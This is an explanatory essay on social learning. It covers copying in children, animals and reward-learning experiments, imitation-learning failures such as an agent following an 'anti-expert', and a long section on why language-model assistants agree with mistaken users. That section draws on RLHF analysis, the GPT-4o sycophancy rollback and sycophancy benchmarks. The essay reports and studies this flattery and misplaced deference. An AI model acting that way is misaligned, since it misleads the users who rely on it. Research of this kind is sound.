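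Neither explanation covers all the evidence. Children who only wanted to please would copy any useless action, but in another of Lyons and colleagues' experiments they ignored actions on a second container that had no physical connection to the reward. Misunderstanding the mechanism also doesn't explain why it matters which adult is in the room. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that both causes play a part, and that their relative importance depends on the situation. McGuigan and Robertson found that children of a similar age did drop the useless steps once the experiment ended, so the evidence on that point is mixed too. Adults also copy useless steps. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as a zoo exhibit and had an apparent visitor open it with some useless steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all of those steps,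 without knowing that they were in an experiment.

Children, chimpanzees and sparrows that knew something relevant before they watched others copied more selectively. Hoehl and colleagues report that children who had first explored a box themselves were later less likely to adopt useless steps than children who had first watched a puppet open it. In another experiment, children who first saw the efficient method used no useless steps, and most resisted adopting them after a later demonstration that included some. The chimpanzees that began with the clear box fit this pattern, as do the sparrows that could already open the covers.

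### Newcomers and sudden changes

Adults can be fairly good at adjusting how much they copy. Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, had 200 people play a farming game in groups of four. In each of 100 rounds, players planted one of four crops. Yields varied from round to round, but one crop averaged three points more than the others. Players could see their own last yield, what the other three had planted and how long each had been in the region, but not what the others had earned.

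Every five rounds, one player swapped places with someone from a second group, which farmed across a river, where a different crop was best. Three times during the game, the best crop could also change on both sides at once. According to the theory in the previous section, players should copy the locals after a move but not after a general change. This made sense in the game because 53% of the other group members were planting the best crop in the first five rounds after a move, but only 31% were after a general change. Random guessing would give 25%.

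Players behaved roughly as the theory recommends. Deffner and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their choices in which a weight of 0 means ignoring others and 1 means relying on them entirely. The average weight was about 0.55 just after a move, halved within about five rounds and eventually fell below 0.2. After a general change, players relied on others much less than after a move and no longer clearly favoured the majority's crop. Players who copied more tended to earn more overall. Deffner and colleagues attribute this to enough people still experimenting for the others to have something worth copying.

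Players did keep some habits after they stopped being useful. Just after a general change, they chose the best crop less often than they would have by guessing, because they carried on planting the old one. They also kept favouring the crops of more experienced players, with no clear difference from their behaviour after a move, although experience of the old conditions was now of little use in the new ones. The task was also easier than it usually is, because players, unlike users of an outdated wiki, got a message reminding them whenever the best crop might have changed.

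### Learning from reward whom to copy

Cultural evolution models usually treat social learning strategies as fixed rules that individuals follow whatever their experience. Researchers have described at least 26 such strategies. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, David Schultner, Lucas Molleman and Björn Lindström propose that people learn these rules from reward, through the same process by which they learn which foods they like.

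In their model, every option has features. Some are non-social, such as the size of a rabbit that a hunter might chase. Others are social, such as the share of other hunters who are chasing rabbits. The learner gives each feature a weight, and the expected value Q of an option is the weighted sum:

Q = (non-social feature × its weight) + (social feature × its weight)

The learner usually picks the option with the higher value. If the values of two options differ by D, it picks the higher-valued one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−D/β)), where a small β means that it rarely picks the other. It then receives a reward R and adds α × (R − Q) × (feature) to the weight of each feature of the option it chose, where α is the speed of learning and Q is the reward it expected. The weights rise if the reward is higher than expected and fall if it is lower.

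Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.1 and all weights start at zero. The learner picks a red square that 80% of other people picked, and earns 1. The weight on red rises to 0.2 and the weight on other people's choices to 0.16. After a second reward for the same choice, the weights are 0.33 and 0.27. Now the learner sees two new colours, one chosen by 80% of others and one by 20%. It values the majority's option 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.16 more, so it picks that option 83% of the time. After two rewarded choices, the learner tends to copy the majority even among options it has never tried.

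"Copy when uncertain" also follows from this arithmetic. Suppose the weight on others' choices is 0.5 and 80% of people choose A, which adds 0.3 to A's advantage over B. A learner with no preference of its own will choose A 95% of the time instead of 50%. But if the learner's own experience already puts B ahead by 0.6, the same crowd raises its chance of choosing A only from 0.2% to 5%. The model doesn't measure uncertainty, but other people's choices have more effect when the learner's own preference is weak. A learner who is confident and wrong will therefore ignore good advice. Past experience of other sources will also have the most influence on unfamiliar questions, where the learner is least able to notice a mistake.

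### Six experiments

Schultner and colleagues tested the model on 1,941 people in six online experiments. In the first, 285 people made 50 choices between two colours, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. They also saw computer-generated choices that were presented as those of 100 earlier participants. For half the participants, about 80% of this crowd chose the better colour, and for the rest, about 80% chose the worse one. Everyone then chose between two new colours that paid out equally often, again with a crowd favouring one of them. On the first of these choices, 92% of people whose crowd had been right followed the majority, compared with 30% of those whose crowd had been wrong.

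The same thing happened when participants saw how much others had earned instead of what they had chosen. When participants saw both earnings and choices, and only one had predicted reward, they tended to follow that one. With four options instead of two, 73% followed the majority if majorities had been right before, and 14% did if majorities had been wrong. Half of the second group picked the least popular option.

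In the fifth experiment, participants went from choosing colours to estimating how many items were on a screen. After giving an estimate, they saw another person's and could revise their own. The median influence of the other person's estimate was 0.36 among people whose crowd had been right about the colours and 0.27 among people whose crowd had been wrong. The difference was modest, but the two tasks had almost nothing in common except that participants could see other people's answers.

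The last experiment bears most directly on private answers. Its 309 participants learned about one pair of colours while watching a reliable crowd and about another pair alone. They chose the better colour about equally often in both cases. The researchers then removed the crowd and had participants choose between the two good colours, which had given equal rewards. Participants preferred the one they had learned about alone. Between the two bad colours, they were more willing to choose the one they had learned about with the crowd. They had therefore learned less about the colours when a crowd also predicted the reward, although their scores with the crowd present didn't show it. The model implies this result because all the weights share the credit for each success.

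If copying rules were fixed, people should have treated the new colours alike whether their crowd had been right or wrong. The learning model also fitted the choices in all six experiments better than a fixed-heuristics model did. But people may still start with a preference. The version of the learning model that generally fitted best gave participants an initial weight on social information, and 30% still followed a misleading majority after 50 rounds. Natural selection may have set these starting weights, which reward then adjusts. Schultner and colleagues accept this possibility, and say that tracing the origins of everyday copying habits would require long studies of children.

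### How quickly such rules form

*Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) uses simulations to study how long it takes to learn when to copy. Two agents each get a strong or weak signal about which of two states the world is in, and earn a reward for guessing correctly. One agent sees the other's guess before making its own.

At a moderate level of noise, strong signals are right 82% of the time, weak ones 61% and all signals together 69%. The agent that guesses first can only follow its signal, so it is right 69% of the time. The other agent should follow its own signal when that signal is strong and copy the first agent when it is weak, because the first agent's guess is right more often than a weak signal. This makes the second agent right 74% of the time. The agents learned this version of "copy when uncertain" from reward alone. Across the conditions that Barfuss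 and colleagues tried, learning in pairs raised average reward by up to 14%.

Agents with an accurate internal model of their environment usually learned about twice as fast in pairs as alone. Agents without one took longer in pairs to settle on a final strategy, although they came close to a lone learner's final reward in about the same time. Learning was slowest in conditions near the point where a different copying rule becomes best, probably because the two rules earn nearly the same there, so reward gives little guidance about which to prefer. Conditions stayed constant within each simulation, so these results concern how fast agents acquire a rule, not how fast they abandon one that has stopped working.

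### What carries over to new sources

A copying rule learned from reward reflects the sources the learner has met, but the learner also applies it to new ones. In the estimation task, trusting other people in general and trusting them only about colours fitted the participants' feedback equally well, as "ask for what is missing" and "ask the user before answering" did for Gopher. Someone used to a crowd whose estimates were bad may therefore ignore a stranger's good estimate, and someone used to a good crowd may accept a bad one.

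People can correct such a rule if they keep finding out how their choices turn out. Participants with a misleading crowd learned to choose against it within 50 rounds, even though they probably started out inclined to follow it. In Schultner and colleagues' simulations, the same individuals moved between copying the majority and copying the minority as the environment became more or less stable. (None of the six experiments turned a reliable crowd into a misleading one partway through, so we don't know how long people would take to lose a trust that the same crowd had earned.)

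Feedback doesn't help if it rewards the copying itself. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Reward is enough for social learning*, give the example of people who win approval for listening to their elders, and so learn to copy them even when the elders are not the best guide to the problem. The children who used the method of whichever adult stayed in the room and the guppies that kept to the shoal may have been responding to a reward of this kind.

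Learners who can reason about a source can stop copying it before they experience bad outcomes. Schultner and colleagues point out that someone who discovers an older demonstrator is cheating can stop trusting that person immediately, whereas someone who learns only from reward has to adjust gradually. But this reasoning takes effort, and people may not attempt it when the source is an anonymous crowd or a page of aggregated reviews.

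## What does an agent trained to follow do when its guide is wrong?

In the best-known case, the agent keeps following its guide even as it loses points by doing so. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the agent to watch someone travel a route in an unfamiliar place and then travel it alone. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes its training. An earlier version, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), has more detail on how it failed.

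### How the agent learned to follow

The agent moved around a simulated landscape and had to visit several coloured spheres in a particular order, over and over. The order changed with every episode (one run of the task), and nothing in the landscape indicated what it was. The agent gained a point for each correct sphere and lost a point for each wrong one, except that the first sphere it touched always earned a point. The reverse order also counted as correct. With five spheres, an agent that picks an order at random has a one in twelve chance of being right.

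Some of the time, the agent was joined by an expert bot, scripted to follow the correct order. The agent earned nothing for staying close to the bot, but following it was an easy way to collect points, whereas trying spheres at random mostly lost them. An agent trained without a bot learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

The team used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. To learn to follow, the agent needed more than reward and a bot to watch. It needed a memory, so that it could connect what it had seen earlier with what to do now. To make it notice the bot, the team also added an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that penalised the agent's network for misjudging where the bot was. Agents that lacked either the memory or this loss scored zero. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used a simpler,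 flat version of the task, had already found that agents without an auxiliary loss failed to benefit from the experts around them.

Two other features of the training taught the agent to do more than follow. One was expert dropout, in which the bot vanished and reappeared at random. An agent whose bot never vanished learned to follow but could not continue alone, while an agent trained with dropout remembered the route. The other was variety. Each episode had a new layout, so the agent could not memorise one path. As it improved, the training program gave it larger worlds, rougher ground and more obstacles.

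Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent gained from the bot by comparing its scores with the bot present throughout, present for the first half and absent. Suppose the bot scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. If the agent scores 20 when the bot stays throughout and 10 when it leaves halfway, the agent only follows, and the measure is the average of 20/20 and 10/20, or 0.75. If the agent still scores 20 when the bot leaves halfway, it has remembered the route, and the measure is 1. An agent that does equally well without the bot gets 0.

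In a small world that never became harder, the agent first learned to follow a bot and then to remember, and the measure rose to 0.75 and then towards 1. It later fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order of the spheres for itself by trying them and noting the result. The agent became more efficient than the bot, but it never learned to do this without first having a bot to follow.

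The team was studying how agents learn from others, so it did not want the agent to reach this last stage. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the team kept the tasks hard enough that learning from the bot always beat independence. Whenever the measure was high, the worlds got harder, and the agent never reached the independent stage. In the terms of Rogers' model, the designers kept adjusting the agent's world so that copying always helped.

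### The anti-expert

Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. They also switched off dropout, so the bot never left. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

Under the scoring rules, an agent that follows a wrong guide can score much worse than one that stands still. Suppose the correct order of five spheres is A, B, C, D, E. A guide that goes A, C, E, B, D is wrong at every move, because it never moves between neighbours in the correct order. An agent that follows it for 20 visits gains one point for the first sphere and loses 19, for a total of −18, while standing still would score 0. An agent that never turned back and never repeated a penalised move would lose at most five points before it knew the order, because only five pairs of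 spheres are not neighbours.

The DeepMind team had seen milder versions of the same failure. In one episode the bot showed the right route for the first half and a wrong one after that, and the agent followed it onto the wrong route. In another, the bot showed a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent went on repeating the wrong route alone. (These are plots of single episodes. The evidence that the agent copied closely is much stronger: in 1,000 trials with a correct bot, every full circuit it completed went in the direction the bot had shown.)

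The agent kept following its guide even though it could observe its own penalties. Its network received the reward from the previous step as an input. Enquist and colleagues' critical learner, which copies first and checks afterwards, would have needed no other information for its check.

The likely reason is how the agent learned to respond to penalties in training. The expert bot was always right, so if the agent lost a point while the bot was around, it must have strayed from the bot's route, and the best response was to follow more closely. With the anti-expert, the same response makes things worse. Misplaced deference may well be rarer on tasks with feedback, as the models of critical learning suggest, but only if the agent has learned that a penalty can mean the guide was wrong.

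*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes one unit in the agent's memory that became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. A penalty weakened this activity when the agent was alone, but not when the expert bot was present. The team hypothesizes that the unit reflects anticipated reward. If so, the agent anticipated reward wherever the bot led. The evidence comes from one unit in a few recorded episodes, and the team did not test whether that unit causes the agent to follow.

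Shah and colleagues classify the case as goal misgeneralization because the agent stayed competent, the rewards in training were correct, and the agent pursued the goal of following its partner in the test. In training, following the partner always meant visiting the spheres in the rewarding order, because the partner bots varied in speed and in how often they vanished but always took the correct order.

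The label "goal misgeneralization" may not fit this agent. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, and this agent could not solve the task without a bot. Perhaps it followed the anti-expert because it had never learned to do anything else. Shah and colleagues also count a system as capable if a little extra training would bring out the skill. The agent in the small world did move on from following to finding the order for itself, so the final agent might have done so too, though that is a guess. But even an agent that didn't know the right order could have stopped touching spheres, which takes no skill at exploring and would not have lost it any reward.

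### Would more varied guides have helped?

Bhoopchand and colleagues called the failure unsurprising because the agent had encountered only near-perfect experts. They proposed training agents with noisy experts and with experts that have other objectives. They expected an agent trained this way to learn which experts to use and when to explore alone.

Varying the training conditions did fix a simpler case. Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment, but during training they placed the coin at random within the last fifth of the level instead of always at the end. The agent then went for the coin wherever it was. This fix is probably harder to apply to guides, because they can be wrong in many ways and designers have to think of the relevant ones in advance.

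Adding random noise to the guide's movement during training may not be enough to teach an agent that its guide can be wrong. The DeepMind agent already coped with noise that it had never met in training. It could still remember the route when up to 30% of the bot's movement was noise, and could follow the bot at 50%. But a noisy bot that still heads for the right sphere is worth following, so an agent can learn to ignore the noise without learning that a guide may be heading for the wrong place.

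In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the proposal. They trained agents beside an expert that could see the hidden solution, but corrupted some of what it saw. The expert therefore sometimes headed straight for the wrong place, which gave the agents a reason to be selective about following it. They also showed the agents the expert less and less often during each episode, so that the agents had to manage alone by the end.

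After training, Cook and colleagues replaced the expert with earlier agents. Each new generation watched the best agent of the previous one and then had to act without it. Over several generations, the agents outperformed others that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. Pure copiers could not have done this, because each generation would have been only as good as the last. So agents trained with a fallible guide can learn to improve on what they see. But the experimenters' program picked the best agent to watch, so the result doesn't measure how well the agents could have chosen for themselves. Also, an expert with corrupted information is still trying to reach the right place, unlike the anti-expert.

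Another clue comes from the earlier flat version of the task, where the experts did not know the order in advance and had to find it by trial and error in each episode. According to *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, the learners let the expert take the penalties for exploring and followed only once it was safe. The same expert was a bad guide early in an episode and a good one later, and the learners learned to tell the difference. Agents trained with the DeepMind bots had no such difference to learn, because those bots knew the order from the first step.

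Agents can also learn whom to copy if they can see how well others are doing. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2022) trained an agent to earn as much as possible in a group searching for good solutions, without telling it what to copy. It learned to favour common choices and successful neighbours, and to balance copying with exploring alone. It beat the standard fixed strategies, even in environments that changed over time. In *Peer Learning* (2023), agents decide whether to take a peer's advice based on the rewards they got from that peer's earlier advice. The sphere-visiting agent never learned to keep this kind of record.

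### Copying without any reward

The DeepMind agent at least earned rewards for its own actions, whereas a learner that only imitates gets none. It learns from recordings of an expert to predict what the expert does in each situation, and it can make mistakes even if the expert never does. Language models begin by imitating, as they learn to predict the next word of text that people wrote.

Suppose an imitator chooses the wrong action in 1% of the situations in its recordings. The recordings contain only situations that the expert got into, and a good expert rarely gets into trouble, so the imitator's first mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar. If it then gets every later step wrong, it will average 37 wrong steps on a 100-step task, rather than the one we might expect from a 1% error rate. On a ten-step task, it would average only about 0.5. Making the task ten times as long multiplies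 the wrong steps by about 70.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the length of the task. The growth is slower if the imitator can recover from its mistakes. In a 100-step task with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, an imitator that goes wrong for five steps after each mistake, rather than for the rest of the task, spends about five steps off course on average. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon later proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what it would have done in the situations the learner reached, and training on those answers as well. A follower with a live guide has some protection against compounding errors because it can look for the guide again after it strays, but how much this helps depends on how good the guide is.

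An imitator can also learn to respond to the wrong part of the situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driver who brakes for a pedestrian in a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the brake is pressed. An imitator that sees both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the driver's behaviour very well, but the light is an effect of braking, so the imitator won't brake for a pedestrian when it drives alone.

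The driver's previous action can mislead an imitator in the same way. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second and the driver always brakes or drives on for at least two seconds at a time. Repeating the driver's action from the previous frame is then right in at least 95% of frames. An imitator that learns this rule predicts the recorded actions well but never starts to brake when it drives. De Haan and colleagues produced this kind of failure in video games by showing the expert's previous action on the screen. The imitators played worse, even though they had more information. One remedy they tested was to train the imitator to work with different subsets of its inputs, then find which subset works best when it acts for itself.

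The sphere-visiting agent made a similar mistake, although it learned from reward. The bot always went where the points were, but the points depended on the order of the spheres, and the bot's position only indicated that order.

A subtler problem arises when the expert can see something that the imitator cannot. Suppose one of two doors is locked and the other is stiff, opening on only half of attempts. The expert knows which door is locked and pulls the other until it opens, so in the recordings a failed pull is always followed by another pull on the same door. An imitator that can't see the lock has to pick a door at random, and if it doesn't open, the imitator copies the recordings and pulls it again. In half of all cases it picks the locked door and pulls it for ever. It should switch after the first failure, which raises the chance that its door is locked from a half to two thirds.

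Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse this problem in *Shaking the Foundations* and call the result a delusion. An expert's choice of the left door is evidence that the door is unlocked. The imitator treats its own choice of that door as if an expert had made it, even though its choice is not evidence about the lock. Their solution is for the learner to treat its own actions as interventions, which reveal hidden facts only through their results. Training can teach this if the expert responds to what the learner does. More recordings of the expert won't help, because the expert never chooses the wrong door in them.

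This makes better-informed experts hard to learn from, even though they are the most worth following. The DeepMind bots were useful only because they had information about the order that the agent lacked. The same problem arises if a language model learns from letters in which doctors state a diagnosis but leave out the test results behind it. The model may learn to state diagnoses just as confidently without any test results, and then treat its own diagnosis as if a doctor had made it when it writes the next sentence.

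### When the expert leaves and the world changes

In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) tested how well different ways of copying prepare a learner for later changes. Their simulated learners searched a grid of 100 squares, divided by walls, for four sites worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points on average. Each learner spent ten episodes beside an expert that had practised for 120, then ten episodes alone. When the expert left, the experimenters either changed nothing else, swapped the values of two sites or moved the starting points by one square. They ran 1,000 simulations of each version.

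Some learners copied the expert's actions by tending to move towards it. Others copied its values. When the expert took an action in a square, these learners raised their own estimate of how good that action was there. Half of each group also built a map of which moves led where, and used it to rehearse moves between real ones.

| What the learner copies | Expert leaves | Expert leaves and two sites swap values | Expert leaves and start points move |
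|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, without a map | Falls below a learner that never had an expert | Collapses | Collapses |
| Actions, with a map | Keeps improving and overtakes the value copiers | Drops, then recovers | Copes without a dip |
| Values, without a map | Stays stable | Drops | Dips slightly, then recovers |
| Values, with a map | Stays stable | Drops, then recovers | Dips slightly, then recovers |

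Learners that copied actions without a map did badly in all three versions, so the main cause was losing the expert, not the changes to the grid. They had stayed close to the expert's path and learned little about the rest of the grid. Learners with a map had spent their time on much the same path, but they could use the map to work out new routes once the expert was gone. Swapping the rewards caused a different problem for the value copiers, because some of the values they had taken from the expert were now wrong. The value copiers with a map corrected those values through experience.

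All these learners kept learning after the expert left, which the DeepMind agent could do only within its memory of the current episode. The expert was also right the whole time it was there, so the experiment shows how learners cope with losing a good guide, but not whether they would stop following one that was wrong.

Keßler and colleagues chose settings for their social learners, such as how strongly to copy, that earned the most in the ten episodes with the expert. They first chose the speed of learning in the same way, but the search kept arriving at speeds so low that the learners hardly learned from their own experience and did poorly once the expert had gone. Keßler and colleagues had to fix the speeds at values that suited learners without an expert. Schultner and colleagues' participants seem to have made the same trade-off, learning less about the colours when they could follow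 a reliable crowd. Learning for oneself adds little to the score when a good guide is always present, so a developer who tunes an agent only under those conditions may remove its ability to learn for itself.

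## Why do assistants agree with users who are mistaken?

Assistants agree with mistaken users partly because the people who rate their answers tend to prefer agreement, and training can turn even a slight preference into a strong habit. Ratings can't be the whole cause, because some models agree with mistaken users before they are trained on ratings. But users often know things the assistant doesn't, so a good assistant should sometimes change its answer when a user disagrees.

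### From ratings to rewards

Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers to users' requests (supervised fine-tuning), and finally to write answers that people prefer. The third stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters choose the better of two answers to the same message.

People can't rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, a second model that predicts what raters would prefer. It gives every answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the first:

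chance of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

If the scores are equal, raters should split evenly. If answer 1 scores one unit more, they should prefer it 73% of the time. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers, while a penalty limits how far it moves from the model as it was before this stage.

The scores favor true answers only as far as the raters do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The raters may share the user's misconception, or they may know better and still like the more supportive answer.

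### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out what such a preference does to the policy. If training reached its objective exactly, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of the optimisation. Agreement with a false view then grows if agreeing answers are over-represented among the base model's high-reward answers. When every answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, the change is

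change in chance of agreeing = p(1 − p) × (A − C) / Z

Here p is the base model's chance of agreeing. A is the average of e^(β × reward) over its agreeing answers, C is the average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers.

Suppose that agreeing always earns one unit more reward than correcting and that β is 1, so A is 2.72 and C is 1. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.21, Z is 1.52, and the chance of agreeing rises to 54%. If the base model agrees only 1% of the time, the chance rises to 2.7%. The bonus for agreeing is the same in both cases, but a model that nearly always corrects the user rarely produces an agreeing answer for training to reinforce.

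Stronger optimisation weakens this protection. With β at 5, the model that started at 0.01 ends at 0.60. Even a small bias among raters has an effect. If they prefer agreement in only 55% of comparisons, the bonus is 0.2 units, and optimisation with β at 5 still raises the first model from 0.30 to 0.54. Strong optimisation gives the most weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers that score extremely well can outweigh a general tendency to reward corrections.

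The result looks like "copy when uncertain", the rule that people can learn from reward, because the user's view has the most influence where the model is undecided. But nothing in the example depends on whether the user is worth copying. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the base model's chance of agreeing equals its confidence that the user is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, multiplies the odds that the user is right by a/(1 − a), where a is how often such users are right. One unit of reward at strength 1 multiplies those odds by 2.72, which is correct for a user who is right 73% of the time. At strength 3, the multiplier would be correct for a user who is right 95% of the time.

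The trained model behaves as if every user had the same fixed reliability. A user who is right half the time gives no information about a two-option question and shouldn't change the model's answer, yet the model still goes from 0.30 to 0.54. To tell sensible copying from amplified agreement, an experimenter would have to vary both the user's reliability and the question's difficulty.

### Rewards that favour agreement

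Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user's belief and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

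They then had a different model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. With more answers to choose from, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. A version of the model trained with RLHF also agreed with mistaken users more than its predecessor did.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have partly rewarded an encouraging tone rather than agreement, because they gave the model different instructions to obtain the two sets of answers. The experiments tested whether agreement would rise or fall, but not whether the change scales with p(1 − p). On most questions the reward favoured the correction, so RLHF can reduce agreement as well as increase it.

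OpenAI had already changed the reward in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The assistant's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

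OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the release and went by the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check because the new reward signal already measured much the same thing, which was whether users liked the answers.

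Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person who wrote the message also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy in this case, since someone who believes a false claim is likely to rate agreement with it as correct. They have not tested this. A simple test would be to have independent raters judge the same answers, then compare the reward models trained on each set of ratings.

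### How far should a user's view move an assistant?

Suppose an assistant is 60% confident in one of two options, and a user who is right about such questions 70% of the time chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's confidence in its own option should fall to 39%, so it should switch. If the assistant started at 95%, its confidence should fall to 89%, and it should keep its answer. A test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy will therefore penalise some good reasoning.

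In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated sycophancy from treating opinions as evidence by varying whose opinion the model saw. They asked models to estimate probabilities, such as how likely a negotiation was to end in a certain way. One version of each question contained no opinion, one said that a named stranger expected the outcome, and one said that the user did. A model that treats opinions only as evidence should respond to the stranger too, so they counted only the extra movement towards the user's opinion as sycophancy.

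All six models with reported results for this measure shifted their estimates further toward an opinion when it was the user's than when it was a stranger's. The extra shift would take an estimate of 50% to only 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but to 76% for the smallest Llama model. GPT-4o mini made about four fifths of its total shift even when the opinion was a stranger's, so a test without that comparison would have greatly overstated its sycophancy. The comparison is imperfect because users may know more about their own affairs than a stranger does, and because mentioning only one person's opinion may hint at what the user thinks.

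Atwell and colleagues also used a baseline that doesn't involve a stranger. They asked each model how likely an outcome was and how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, then used the answers to calculate what the model should believe after seeing the evidence. When a model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, adding the user's opinion tended to increase its error. When it had reacted too weakly, the opinion tended to reduce the error, but only by accident. This method works even when nobody knows the right answer, as with moral questions, but it tests only whether a model's beliefs are consistent with one another, not whether they are correct.

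A third approach is to choose questions on which the user's opinion should carry almost no weight. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) used 349 claims about the world on which users were unlikely to have evidence that a model lacked. One claim was that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety and depression scores by more than a stated amount. They removed any message that offered new evidence or arguments, so almost any shift in the model's answer towards the user's view was too much.

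### How much models agree

Research on sycophancy in language models began with smaller and less capable systems. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues tested whether five assistants matched users' views, gave way on facts or repeated users' mistakes. They found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the study accounted for its truthfulness and other qualities. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites another early finding that asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average.

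Current models differ widely in how far they move toward a user's view. Botas and colleagues had AI judges estimate how strongly each message and each reply supported a claim, and measured how far the replies moved with the messages. A score of 0 means the user's view made no difference, while 100 would mean the model moved as far as the user did. If a user goes from undecided to 90% confident, an undecided model with a score of 28 moves to about 65%, and one with a score of 70 moves to 82%. The table gives the scores of six flagship models as of August 2026.

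| Model | When the user asks a question | When the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested deferred more when the user assigned a task. The second column covers only tasks where accuracy clearly matters. In their example, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A model that would dispute the claim in conversation may write the report without comment. It could instead write the report and point out the doubtful assumption.

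These scores measure one kind of deference, in single English messages. A model that never changed its mind, even when given good evidence, would also score close to zero. The ranking stayed much the same whichever AI judges did the scoring, but the scores themselves varied, so the gap between 1 and 28 is more meaningful than the gap between 5 and 7.

Personal advice needs a different test, because it often has no right answer. One test, ELEPHANT, checks whether a model protects the user's self-image. For example, it presents a quarrel from each person's side in turn, and a model fails if it tells both people they did nothing wrong. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports that, in the study that introduced ELEPHANT, models giving advice protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than humans did.

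*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by other researchers in which sycophantic models made people less inclined to help others, more dependent on the model, more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. The models also misled novices who were trying to solve problems. A user may therefore rate an agreeable answer highly and still be worse off for it, which is a reason not to treat approval as a measure of help.

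### Did raters reward agreement, or did the habit misgeneralize?

Sycophancy comes from misspecification if raters rewarded agreement with mistaken users. It could also be a misgeneralized habit if the feedback was sound but users were usually right. In that case, always agreeing with users would have scored almost the same in training as agreeing only when they were right. By Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, a few mistaken users may not be enough to rule out the simpler habit of always agreeing.

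The GPT-4o episode, the scores of public reward models, and Sharma and colleagues' analysis of raters all support misspecification. The main evidence that it is not a complete explanation comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each training stage. They used ELEPHANT, a test of whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, and a test of whether it echoes opinions.

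In all nine combinations of model and test, sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% as high as after preference training, the stage that uses comparisons between answers. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before either stage, the models sided with the user's opinion about 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. No rater had rewarded them for this, but they may have learned that text following a description of someone's views usually fits those views.

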